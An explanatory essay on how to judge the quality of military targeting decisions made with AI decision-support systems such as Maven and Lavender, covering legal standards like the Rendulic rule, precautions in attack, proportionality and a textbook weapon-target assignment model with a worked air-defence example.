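# Evaluating the quality of military decisions made with AI decision-support systems

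## What the systems recommend and what a good decision could mean

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses data and offers a person assessments or recommendations, which that person may accept or reject. Armed forces use them to find targets in sensor data, match weapons to those targets and draft plans. Computers have done parts of this work for decades. Air-defence crews have long had software that picks out objects in the sky, and a program that calculates how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel is also a decision-support system. The newer systems rely on machine learning, in which developers train a model on many examples instead of writing all its rules by hand.

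With an AI-DSS, a person still makes the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. One can therefore ask whether that person decided well. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes the goal as "making better decisions faster", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Speed can be timed, but judging whether a decision is better requires a standard, and there is more than one to choose from. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" presumes a benefit, when in many instances the software appears to diminish the human role.

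### From data to strike

Suppose an army is hunting for a truck-mounted rocket launcher near a village. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the steps that lead to a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, shows how one platform connects many of these steps. Palantir builds the platform for the US military. It combines sensor and intelligence data on a single map and supports targeting decisions.

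The systems use data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, detects an object in a drone's video, and a labelled yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Other sources may help to confirm the label. For example, a camera may show that an unfamiliar shape picked up by radar on a road is a truck. At this stage the output is only a claim about what the object is, such as a launcher, and an analyst accepts or corrects it.

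Before a launcher on a map can be proposed as a target, someone has to establish what it contributes to the enemy's operations, that the law permits an attack on it and that an attack would serve the mission. Software can also help with this assessment by analysing networks of related objects or people and ranking them.

The next decision is what to hit the truck with. A Maven algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other strike assets, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. It produces a weapon-target pairing, the choice of which weapon to use against which target. Militaries also calculate what a given warhead would do to the truck and its surroundings, and use the result to estimate the likely harm to civilians.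 In many forces, if the estimate exceeds a set threshold, a more senior officer makes the decision.

Then a person approves the strike or refuses it. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires that person to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. An estimate of collateral damage can inform that judgement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the estimate can never replace the judgement and that the person who decides remains responsible.

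In Maven, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the sensor feeds. The next step is damage assessment, which covers whether the weapon destroyed the launcher and whether it harmed anyone else. The findings inform a decision to attack again or to open an investigation.

Putting all of this on one platform saves a great deal of time, but it also lets errors pass from one step to the next. The ICRC report describes a hypothetical chain in which one system identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third selects the weapon, each feeding the next, with fewer people along the way to catch a mistake. If, for illustration, each system gives sound output 95 times in 100 and their errors are independent, all three will be sound in about 86 cases in 100. An officer who sees only the final proposal has no direct way to tell which 14 to refuse. Holland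 Michel worries that the officer is then left to decide only whether to trust the system.

### Four jobs that fail differently

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. For judging decisions, it is useful to group the systems by the job they do.

Systems that process intelligence produce descriptions of the world, which can be wrong. The company Primer markets software that translates and summarises Russian audio. Wood and colleagues point out that a poorly trained system might flag harmless expressions in a local dialect as suspect. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with images. A model that learned to identify flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily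 work on pictures of Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators cannot always tell when performance has dropped.

Target nomination adds an inference to the description. Wood and colleagues describe how Israel's Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. The conclusion could be false even if all of those facts were correct, since a family that has fled its home also changes residence often. Wood and colleagues also warn that such a system lets people hand over the weighty part of the choice, which is who might live or die. A nomination is closer to the strike than the output of an intelligence system, but they add that an intelligence system can make exactly the same mistakes just as badly.

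Matching weapons to targets is the job best suited to a computer, since it often comes down to a well-defined mathematical problem. But even a perfect solution to that problem can be a bad recommendation if the fuel figure is an hour old, the formula leaves out something the commander cares about, or the target has been misidentified, such as a truck mistaken for a launcher.

Planning tools draft courses of action (COAs), which are proposals to a commander for possible ways to carry out a mission. Even a routine COA may involve hundreds of steps, many of which depend on what the enemy will do. Probasco and colleagues distinguish forecasts based on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from forecasts of human choices. They cite research that found few tactical or operational models for forecasting human choices have ever been adequately validated. A flawed plan is therefore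 hard to recognise. It may read well, and nobody can rerun the battle with a different plan to compare the results.

The ICRC report also distinguishes rule-based programs from systems built on machine learning, and this distinction applies to all four jobs. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, and a user can read the rule. A machine-learning system may give different outputs for similar inputs, for unclear reasons. This contrast is a little overstated, because many trained image classifiers also always give the same output for the same input. Even then, a user can't simply look up the rule, because no person wrote it down.

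### What is in use in late 2026

Maven is the largest of these platforms for which public figures exist. A senior Pentagon official told a September conference that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All US combatant commands use it, and the Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one target roughly every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, but it does show how many decisions an evaluator would have to examine.

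Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Palantir connects them to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents or set up interactive assistants. A former Maven technology chief said that such models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. In the launcher example, a vision model would find the truck, and a language model might summarize what else has moved along that road this month and suggest how to respond.

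CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications. An invented justification may do more damage than a missing one, because it gives the officer a reason not to investigate further.

The model inside the platform can also change. Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over contract limits on the model's use led the Pentagon to switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael added that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to the Anthropic model and found Grok faster than both. User preference and speed do not show whether the new models give more accurate answers, and neither do test results for the old one.

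Israel's Gospel nominates structures as targets, as Lavender nominates people. It uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, bridges, tunnels and other infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve lethal or destructive action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, published in 2024, so outsiders know far less about its current state than about Maven's. Ukraine's forces use Delta, which gathers reports from drones, sensors and people on a shared digital map. Delta mainly shows commanders where things are, so it is closer to intelligence processing than to target nomination.

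### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality means how good a choice was given the information, time and options the decision-maker had. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including by chance. A decision's quality doesn't always match its outcome because some uncertainty cannot be removed. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. After enough tosses, one can be nearly certain that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. Similarly, the best available plan may still fail one time in five.

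| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Two independent sources confirm a launcher in an empty field. The commander picks a small warhead, which destroys the launcher and hurts no civilians. | A commander makes every feasible check on an arms depot. A family has just taken shelter in its cellar, which nobody could have known, and the strike kills them. |
| **Bad decision** | An officer approves a proposed building without opening the file. By luck it is an ammunition store with no civilians nearby. | An officer approves a building from an old database entry and ignores a current image that shows families living there. The strike kills them. |

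The ICRC report supports both mixed cells. Holland Michel allows that harm from a fault the decision-maker could not reasonably have known about might count as "blameless", like harm from a malfunctioning missile fuse. The report also considers a series of strikes that follow a system's recommendation and harm no civilians. If nobody in the chain of command understands the system well enough, the absence of civilian harm cannot on its own prove that they met their legal obligations.

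Two biases make the cells hard to tell apart. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about how the decision was made. Anyone who reads about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, starts out knowing that the building was a school, and has to make an effort to ask what the people who approved the strike knew or could have found out.

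Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. If a careful procedure harms civilians in 2 strikes out of 100 and a careless one in 6, harm is three times as likely under the careless procedure, so a single harmful strike is a good reason to investigate. A single strike that harms no civilians is very little evidence either way, since the careful procedure produces 98 of them in every 100 and the careless one 94. Damage assessments prompt investigations when they find harm, so a careless officer who got lucky is unlikely to face questions.

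### What exactly is under judgement

In a harder version of the launcher case, the system labels a truck beside a farm at dusk as a rocket launcher, with 90 percent confidence, and recommends striking it with a missile. An officer looks at the picture, agrees and approves the strike. The truck was a drilling rig, there to dig a well, and its raised mast looked like a launch rail.

One can grade the system's recommendation. It was wrong, but a single error at 90 percent confidence does not prove the system is defective. The proper test is calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten of the claims it makes at 90 percent confidence should be correct. Measuring calibration requires a large set of cases in which somebody later established the truth.

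Evaluators need to examine the officer's decision differently, by asking whether the officer looked for signs that the label was wrong and had time to ask for a second source. People can fail by following bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion), so agreement with the system doesn't by itself make a decision good or bad. An officer can also respond well to a bad recommendation by rejecting it.

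The organisation also makes decisions, such as the confidence level at which a detection reaches an officer's screen, how often to refresh the imagery, how many proposals one person should handle in an hour and how to train operators. The U.S. Army reported in 2026 that it was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible, and its instructors began developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. A study of one operator's choice cannot show whether the Army's eight hours are enough. CSET likewise treats organisational biases separately from user biases and the limits of the software. Its recommendations include formal qualification for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units and written records of system flaws and user mistakes.

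Confusing these three objects can put blame on the wrong person. If the software gave no hint that the label depended on the shape of a mast, and the unit allowed half a minute per proposal, a finding of "human error" would blame the officer for choices other people made. The ICRC report warns that individual users could bear full responsibility for failures beyond the scope of their own judgement. It also warns of the opposite danger, that responsibility is spread over so many people that each can disown it. The objects overlap, because how a screen presents a recommendation influences what the officer does with it. Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to also consider the human and the machine as a single system.

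### Four standards

Under the legal standard, a decision was acceptable if a reasonable commander, in the same circumstances and with the information reasonably available, could have made it. In operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources, a decision is good if the chosen weapon-target pairing scores well against the alternatives in a model. A third standard is explainability, which is met if the user or a later reviewer could find out why the system made its recommendation and check those reasons against the evidence. The last standard is whether many such decisions, taken together, produced better results than another way of deciding would have.

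The drilling rig case fares differently under each standard. The officer may well meet the reasonable commander standard if no available source showed a rig and circumstances did not allow a further check. The recommended missile may score very well, because the model took "launcher" as an input and never tested it. If the officer had no way to learn that the label depended on the mast, the decision fails the test of checkable reasons, and would have failed even if the truck had been a launcher. The decision can't yet be judged by results, because one mistaken strike in ten could be an improvement on the unit's earlier record or a sharp decline from it. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined this kind of question for early US military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the use of AI had reduced harm.

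The verdicts differ because each standard depends on different facts. One depends on what the officer knew or could have known that evening, and another on the numbers in the model. The checkability standard depends on what the system let people trace, and the results standard depends on many other strikes. New facts can therefore change one verdict without changing the others. If a farmer's photograph of the rig turned up a month later, it would correct the strike record and might lower the unit's success rate. It would count against the officer only if someone could reasonably have obtained it, or something like it, before the aircraft fired the missile.

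## Judging the decision by the information available at the time

The reasonable commander standard leaves out facts that came to light only after the decision. There is a strong case for this rule, because only facts within reach at the time can guide a commander's choice. Suppose two officers make the same checks, see the same picture at dusk, and each attack a truck. One truck is a launcher and the other is a drilling rig. A rule that condemned only the second officer would punish bad luck, and neither officer could learn from it what to do differently next time. Punishing every mistake would give commanders a motive to check their targets, but also a motive to refuse any attack that carried some doubt, as nearly all attacks do.

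### The Hostage case

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, who commanded a German army in the far north of Europe in 1944. *The Hostages Trial*, the official law report of his case, gives the facts as the judges saw them. In September Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave German troops fourteen days to leave. Two of Rendulic's corps had to fight their way about 1,000 kilometres over poor roads to reach Norway. In mid-October the high command recalled his four best divisions, roughly halving the army's strength. During the retreat Rendulic's troops removed most of the population of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed its houses, bridges and harbours so thoroughly that the damage was still visible three years later.

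Rendulic's defence was military necessity. Soviet troops were in pursuit, with open land routes and ships that could land a force behind the German lines. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. But the Soviet army did not follow up the retreat as expected.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow an army to destroy enemy property only where the necessities of war urgently require it. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the danger had not existed. The judges still acquitted Rendulic of the devastation because they felt obliged to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They convicted him on other counts, including the murder of civilians.

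Later research has cast more doubt on the verdict than on the rule. Nobuo Hayashi summarises this work in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Historians now think that Rendulic wanted some destruction but regarded burning the whole region as a distraction from the retreat. The idea came from Josef Terboven, the German governor of Norway, who had political reasons for leaving an empty province to the returning Norwegian government. Hitler approved it on 28 October, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day, citing military necessity. The prosecutors never asked why the destruction was so uniform when the threat varied from place to place, and the judges took Rendulic's account of the situation largely at face value. The judges also did not explain the basis in international law for a rule against second-guessing.

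So the commander the rule is named after probably did not hold the belief on which his successful defence rested. The rule itself could still be sound, since the tribunal could have applied it and disbelieved him. But applying it requires evidence, from the time, of what the commander believed and why. Without that evidence, the standard would favour whoever gives the most convincing account afterwards. Hayashi also asks whether, if the Soviet army had advanced and the devastation had slowed it down, that good result should have excused a measure conceived for another purpose. If the aim is to judge the decision, it should not, because hindsight has to be excluded whether it helps or hurts the commander.

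In the same judgment, *The Hostages Trial*, the judges were much stricter with several of Rendulic's co-defendants, who pleaded ignorance of mass killings in the Balkans. The judges held that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at headquarters, and must demand better reports if those he receives are inadequate. A commander who fails to do so "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". These passages concern generals who governed occupied territory for months, so they apply only by analogy to an officer with minutes to decide, but they establish that ignorance excuses a commander only if the commander did not cause it.

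### From one judgment to a general standard

Canada, the United Kingdom and other governments adopted the rule when they ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out precautions in attack. They declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. Military manuals repeated the rule, and courts refined it, most clearly in the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a report by the Danish Centre for Military Studies, quotes the judgment's test, which is whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

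That wording sets a stricter standard for commanders than the Nuremberg judges did when they asked whether Rendulic could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was necessary. According to Hayashi, the law now requires a mistaken belief to be both honest and reasonable, and an attacker who makes a mistake because they didn't check the available information has acted unreasonably.

The American version is looser. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that customary law does not inhibit commanders from acting on the information available to them in doubtful cases. The 2023 revision, which Lawfare compares with the old text, requires a good-faith decision based on the information available at the time, together with feasible precautions to verify the target. When the US Department of Defense announced the revision, it stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at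 the speed of relevance". A commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series notes that the manual still omits "reasonably" before "available". The omission could matter a good deal once a commander's screen connects to a very large store of data, because "available" might mean only what is in front of the commander or everything the network holds.

### What the officer had, and what was available

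An evaluator who applies the standard must ask what information the commander had, what more was reasonably available, which precautions were feasible, and whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same conclusion. These questions can be applied to a scenario published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. At 02:47 an officer receives a recommendation to strike, with a confidence of 0.94. A coalition partner supplied the model, and the partner's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours building up the target's pattern of life. The officer has ninety seconds, and the legal adviser has thirty of those. The officer improvises a few questions and authorises the strike, which goes well. The article attributes the result to luck, because published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for a recommendation that comes from AI.

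With a paper file, the information available to an officer was roughly the contents of the file. With an AI-DSS, an evaluator must distinguish between what the model processed, what the screen displayed and what the officer took in during ninety seconds. The recommendation drew on sixteen hours of surveillance, but the officer saw a summary of it. The officer also had the figure of 0.94, but this is a conclusion without its grounds. The Centre for Military Studies makes a similar point about Lavender. Commanders have always used data from sensors, but a person used to assess it, and with Lavender the software does.

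A review must also consider information the officer did not have but could have found. The ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) describes a broad duty to base decisions on information from all sources available at the relevant time. The Nuremberg judges presumed that generals knew the reports at their headquarters, and one could argue that an officer likewise has available everything in a connected system. But staff officers wrote those reports for the general to read, while nobody wrote the millions of records in a targeting platform for the officer using it.

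On a more workable reading, data is available if a competent officer, with the access, time and search tools at hand, would have had reason to look for it and could have found it. Suppose a permit for the well existed in the drilling rig case. It was available if it appeared as an icon on a map layer that the officer could switch on with one click. It was hardly available if it was in a scanned document that only a search for the drilling company's name would have found. If it was on a partner's network that the officer's account could not access, it was unavailable to the officer, though perhaps not to the headquarters that set the permissions.

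Better software moves these boundaries. If an assistant built on a language model can report within ten seconds what civilian activity anyone has recorded within 500 metres of a point, an officer can readily find the scanned permit. Failing to ask therefore makes the officer's decision harder to defend than it would have been ten years ago. The decision is easier to defend if the officer asks and receives a false "none recorded", provided there were grounds to trust the tool for that sort of query.

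Connected data can also reintroduce hindsight bias. An investigator who already knows about the rig searches for "drilling" and finds the permit at once. The officer saw what looked like a launcher and had no reason to search for that word. To reconstruct the decision fairly, investigators therefore have to consider which searches the situation suggested at the time, as well as what the database contained.

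### Which precautions were feasible

Under Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or orders an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. Feasible means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. The duty is unusual because a state can argue that a particular check is too burdensome, an argument it cannot make against the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects.

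On this reading, an evaluator has to find out who or what set the ninety-second limit at 02:47, because the officer's clock doesn't show the reason for it. If the target is about to drive into a crowded town, the officer has a good reason not to wait for a second source. If the limit exists only because thirty more recommendations are in the queue, waiting means that the unit handles fewer targets that night, which is a much weaker reason to skip a check.

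Wolf also argues that the duty begins long before anyone sees the system's output. Someone first decides which group of people or objects the force may lawfully attack, how to sort them, and which features mark a member of the group. The system then classifies individuals, and someone has to locate each one and confirm the identity. An error at any of these stages can kill a civilian, even if the other stages were done carefully. Wolf imagines a force that gathers ample evidence that a factory is a military objective, then wastes it by ordering its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from civilian ones nearby.

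An AI-DSS adds a stage that older procedures often lacked. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform only has to recognise the uniform. When a system compiles a list in advance, it must correctly identify a named person as a member of the armed group, and someone must then correctly identify the person in a particular house as the one on the list.

The choice of method is itself a precaution, and the scale of use matters to that choice. Suppose a team of analysts examines 100 files a week and wrongly approves two. With software, it examines 1,000 and wrongly approves twenty. The error rate is still 2%, and each decision may be as defensible as before, but ten times as many people have died by mistake. Judging each decision separately cannot reveal this increase. Wolf's analysis can at least be applied to the earlier decision to adopt the faster method, because that decision also involved harm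 to civilians and had an alternative.

The tools may also raise the standard. Another commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with methods of gathering and combining information. A check that would have taken a staff a day in 1944 may now take seconds, which would make it hard to call the check impracticable.

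### Whether a reasonable commander could have decided this way

The law does not require certainty. A third commentary in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series argues that forces may sometimes attack a target despite some doubt, and that to hold otherwise would contradict long state practice. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander could have reached the conclusion, so one careful officer may approve a recommendation that another refuses, and both may meet that test.

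The legal standard separates acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones but does not rank the acceptable ones. This severely limits its use in judging whether an AI-DSS improves decisions. A tool could turn a unit's excellent decisions into barely defensible ones without changing any legal verdict.

Lawyers also disagree about what the evaluator should imagine. In *Empathy at War*, Jeutner (2024) distinguishes asking whether an act was reasonable from asking whether the commander acted as a reasonable commander would have. An evaluator can answer the first question by comparing the strike with the evidence for it, but must take up another person's perspective to answer the second. If an officer approves a well-supported target without opening the file, the act may count as reasonable because the evidence supported it, but the officer has not acted as a reasonable commander would, since a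 reasonable commander would have checked the file first.

The second version is more useful for an AI-DSS because it covers what the officer noticed, doubted and asked about the recommendation. But the reasonable commander is an imagined person, and evaluators are likely to model that person partly on what real commanders do. Press reports claimed that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender nomination before approving it, figures the Israeli military rejects as baseless. If an army did work at this speed for years, and evaluators took "reasonable" to mean "usual", 20 seconds would become the standard. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of this kind of downward drift, in which states accept less human judgement and let probabilistic outputs replace legal assessment. The standard can counter this drift only if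 the imagined commander takes the duties of precaution seriously, whatever colleagues do.

### Relying on the tool, ignoring it and overruling it

Commanders already rely on radars, maps and human analysts without knowing exactly how often each is wrong. This is generally considered reasonable because the organisation tests its equipment and trains its analysts, and commanders learn from experience when each tends to fail. With a new AI-DSS, they may have neither the tests nor the experience, so following its recommendations without knowing its error rate may be harder to justify.

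The confidence score does not supply the missing information, and even a good test result can mislead. Suppose a system screens 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list contains 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so about 35 names in every 100 are wrong, although the developer can truthfully report that the system clears 99 civilians out of 100. If half the people screened were fighters, only about one flagged name in 90 would be wrong. An officer who knows the test result but not the proportion of fighters in the population can't tell how many of the flagged names are likely to be wrong.

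The Centre for Military Studies recommends giving Danish commanders enough information about training, testing and risk to meet the legal standard. It also holds that commanders have a duty to disregard a system that consistently produces errors, and must stop using one as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability. This is sound, but the duty to act on doubt does little if nobody tells commanders about the reasons to doubt a system.

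Relying on a system seems reasonable if someone competent has tested this version on this kind of target in similar surroundings, and the officer knows the main ways it fails. The officer probably does not need to know the exact error rate. A change of supplier, such as Maven's in 2026, can remove that basis for reliance even though the screen looks much the same. The Cove proposes a warning flag on recommendations from models that were recently updated or supplied by a partner. Its draft script for legal advisers begins with the question of whether the target is lawful on the verification the unit holds "independent of the AI". Where the tests are missing, this is the right question because it leads the officer to treat the recommendation as a lead to follow up.

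Having the tool might also create a duty to use it. No treaty names particular software, but the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian is broad. If a system can show within seconds that a building has filled with people since morning, an officer who attacks without consulting it has skipped an easy check. There is no similar duty to consult a system that only finds more targets, because humanitarian law never obliges a commander to attack anyone.

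The need to justify overruling the system is similarly one-sided. Humanitarian law doesn't require an officer to explain rejecting a nominated target, though superiors may well want an explanation. But an officer who attacks despite the system's warning of civilians needs a reason for discounting that warning, because it was part of the information available at the time. An image that was a day old, or a report moments earlier from an observer on the ground that the building was empty, could be a good reason.

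Armed forces can easily make the mistake of requiring a written justification when a user rejects a system's recommendation but not when they accept it. This makes agreement the easier option in cases where the law requires care. Experiments are needed to measure how much users defer to such systems in practice, but this requirement clearly encourages deference.

### Does a number displace the judgement?

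Proportionality is the rule against excessive civilian harm. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that AI-DSS threaten the judgement this rule requires. Dorsey accepts that the systems can improve awareness of a situation and may help to prevent violations, but worries that they reduce a legal and ethical judgement to a calculation, and that commanders then approve unlawful strikes that the software seems to justify.

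The rule requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Suppose the estimate for a strike on a launcher is four civilian deaths. A reasonable commander might accept that if the launcher is about to fire on a town, but four deaths may well be excessive if it has broken down and a tractor is towing it away. The estimate is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the harm is excessive. It may also leave out things that matter, such as a second explosion from stored ammunition or the loss of a village's only water pump.

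Dorsey then considers how numbers affect the people who use them. The main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which US forces required a more senior officer's approval. This value did not define what was lawful, but a commander with a threshold of ten who sees an estimate of eight may feel that the matter is settled. Psychologists call the influence of a first number on later judgements anchoring. According to Dorsey, the habit of quantifying war predates AI, but AI spreads it faster and further.

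Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same law. An expert report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy records the view that faster, more widespread and more complex analysis helps commanders comply, because the law calls for decisions based on all available sources. A commander with more information than any staff can read needs help to consider it all. In a city, software may prevent a strike by detecting a queue outside a bakery that a tired analyst would have missed.

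Dorsey is right about the nature of the judgement, but it does not follow that numbers do harm. The rule refers to harm that commanders "expect", and an expectation is a forecast, which calculation can improve. Someone who believes that a strike will kill nobody, when a sound estimate is four deaths, will not judge its proportionality well, however thoughtful they are. Estimates do harm when people treat them as the whole judgement, and whether people do so is an empirical question. Dorsey's historical examples make it plausible, but they do not show how often it happens with an AI-DSS, or whether commanders without one judge proportionality any better.

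The hopeful view has a gap too, because it assumes that armed forces will spend the time they save on checking. The Centre for Military Studies cites a reported estimate that Israel's Gospel can produce 200 targets in 10 days, where 25 to 30 analysts would need 200 days, so output rises from one target a day to twenty. If a review team works ten hours a day and stays the same size, its time for each target falls from ten hours to thirty minutes. The hopeful view would be right if the team instead examined one target a day with far better information than before. The kind of information also matters, because a system built to find fighters adds little to what a commander knows about civilians nearby.

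Both accounts can therefore be true of the same software in different units. To find out which account fits a given unit, an evaluator would need to know how long its reviewers spend on each target, what they look at besides the estimate, and how often they refuse a strike that falls below the threshold.

### When the institution keeps its commanders ill informed

If commanders answer only for what they could have known, an armed force can protect them by making sure they know little. Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, whose work Hayashi summarises, observe that a military distributes, suppresses and withholds knowledge among its own personnel. A drone operator can hardly bypass superiors to inspect hidden target data. The operator's belief may be reasonable given the information received, even though the process that produced it was not.

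Current American policy supports the objection to some extent. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams" along with other mechanisms meant to limit civilian harm. That leaves fewer people to tell a commander about the clinic beside the depot. A commander who never hears of the clinic passes the test more easily, even though the clinic is in more danger.

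The usual reply is that legal responsibility extends beyond the officer who approved the strike. The Nuremberg judges refused to let generals benefit from their own failure to demand reports. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets. The duty of precaution also applies to those who plan attacks, and Wolf reads this as including the people who choose the sorting method and the features it uses. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so a claim against the state does not depend on finding a guilty individual.

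This reply answers much of the objection, but it has a weak point. Hayashi reports the view that there is no violation of humanitarian law at all when a commander acts reasonably on the available information, even if the commander is mistaken. If so, the state is not responsible for a violation in the strike itself, and a claimant would have to show a separate breach further up, such as a failure to verify or to pass on what another office knew. Lawyers have not settled whether a state can plead an honest mistake when one of its own departments held the correct facts.

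The decisions further up also attract less attention, which is a practical difficulty. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey and a co-author, 2026) argues that the "red lines" AI companies announce for military use focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons, and divert attention from the decision-support tools those companies are helping to build. Yet the test still works well on these earlier decisions. Suppose a ministry kept a register of well permits, and the army chose not to connect it to the targeting system. The officer who mistook the rig for a launcher may have done nothing wrong, but one can still ask what the people who left the register out knew about the risk of such mistakes, what they could have found out, and how much it would have cost to connect it.

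## Judging the decision by a score for each weapon-target pairing

Analysts can use operations research to rank decisions that the legal test treats as equally acceptable. They list the possible choices, estimate how likely each is to succeed and what success would be worth, and calculate one score for each choice. All the inputs can be recorded before firing, so an evaluator can grade a weapon-target pairing before knowing whether the weapon hits, and the result doesn't change the grade.

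### The weapon-target assignment problem

The mathematician Merrill Flood suggested a model for assigning weapons to targets at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter in the journal *Operations Research*. In *A Target-Assignment Problem*, Manne (1958) noted that this problem closely resembles assigning staff to jobs. It is harder in that two weapons can share a target, and the second adds less than the first because the first may already have destroyed it. Manne showed that linear programming, a standard method for allocation problems, still usually comes close to the right answer.

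Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give what is now the classic statement. The planner chooses the assignment that leaves the smallest expected value of surviving targets. For individual weapons, this means minimising

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that weapon. The decision is xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can go to only one target. Π means multiply over all the weapons, and Σ means add over all the targets. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons sent elsewhere don't change the product.

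In air defence, the targets are incoming missiles. If Vⱼ is the value of whatever missile j is about to hit, the total is the expected loss.

### Two interceptors and two missiles

Missile 1 is heading for an asset worth 10 and missile 2 for an asset worth 6. The defender has two interceptors, A and B, with one shot each. A stops missile 1 with probability 0.8 and missile 2 with probability 0.7. B stops missile 1 with probability 0.6 and missile 2 with probability 0.1. There are four ways to use both shots.

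| Assignment | Expected loss | Chance that at least one missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A on 2, B on 1 | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8 | 58% |
| Both on 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 | 100% |
| A on 1, B on 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4 | 92% |
| Both on 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 11.6 | 100% |

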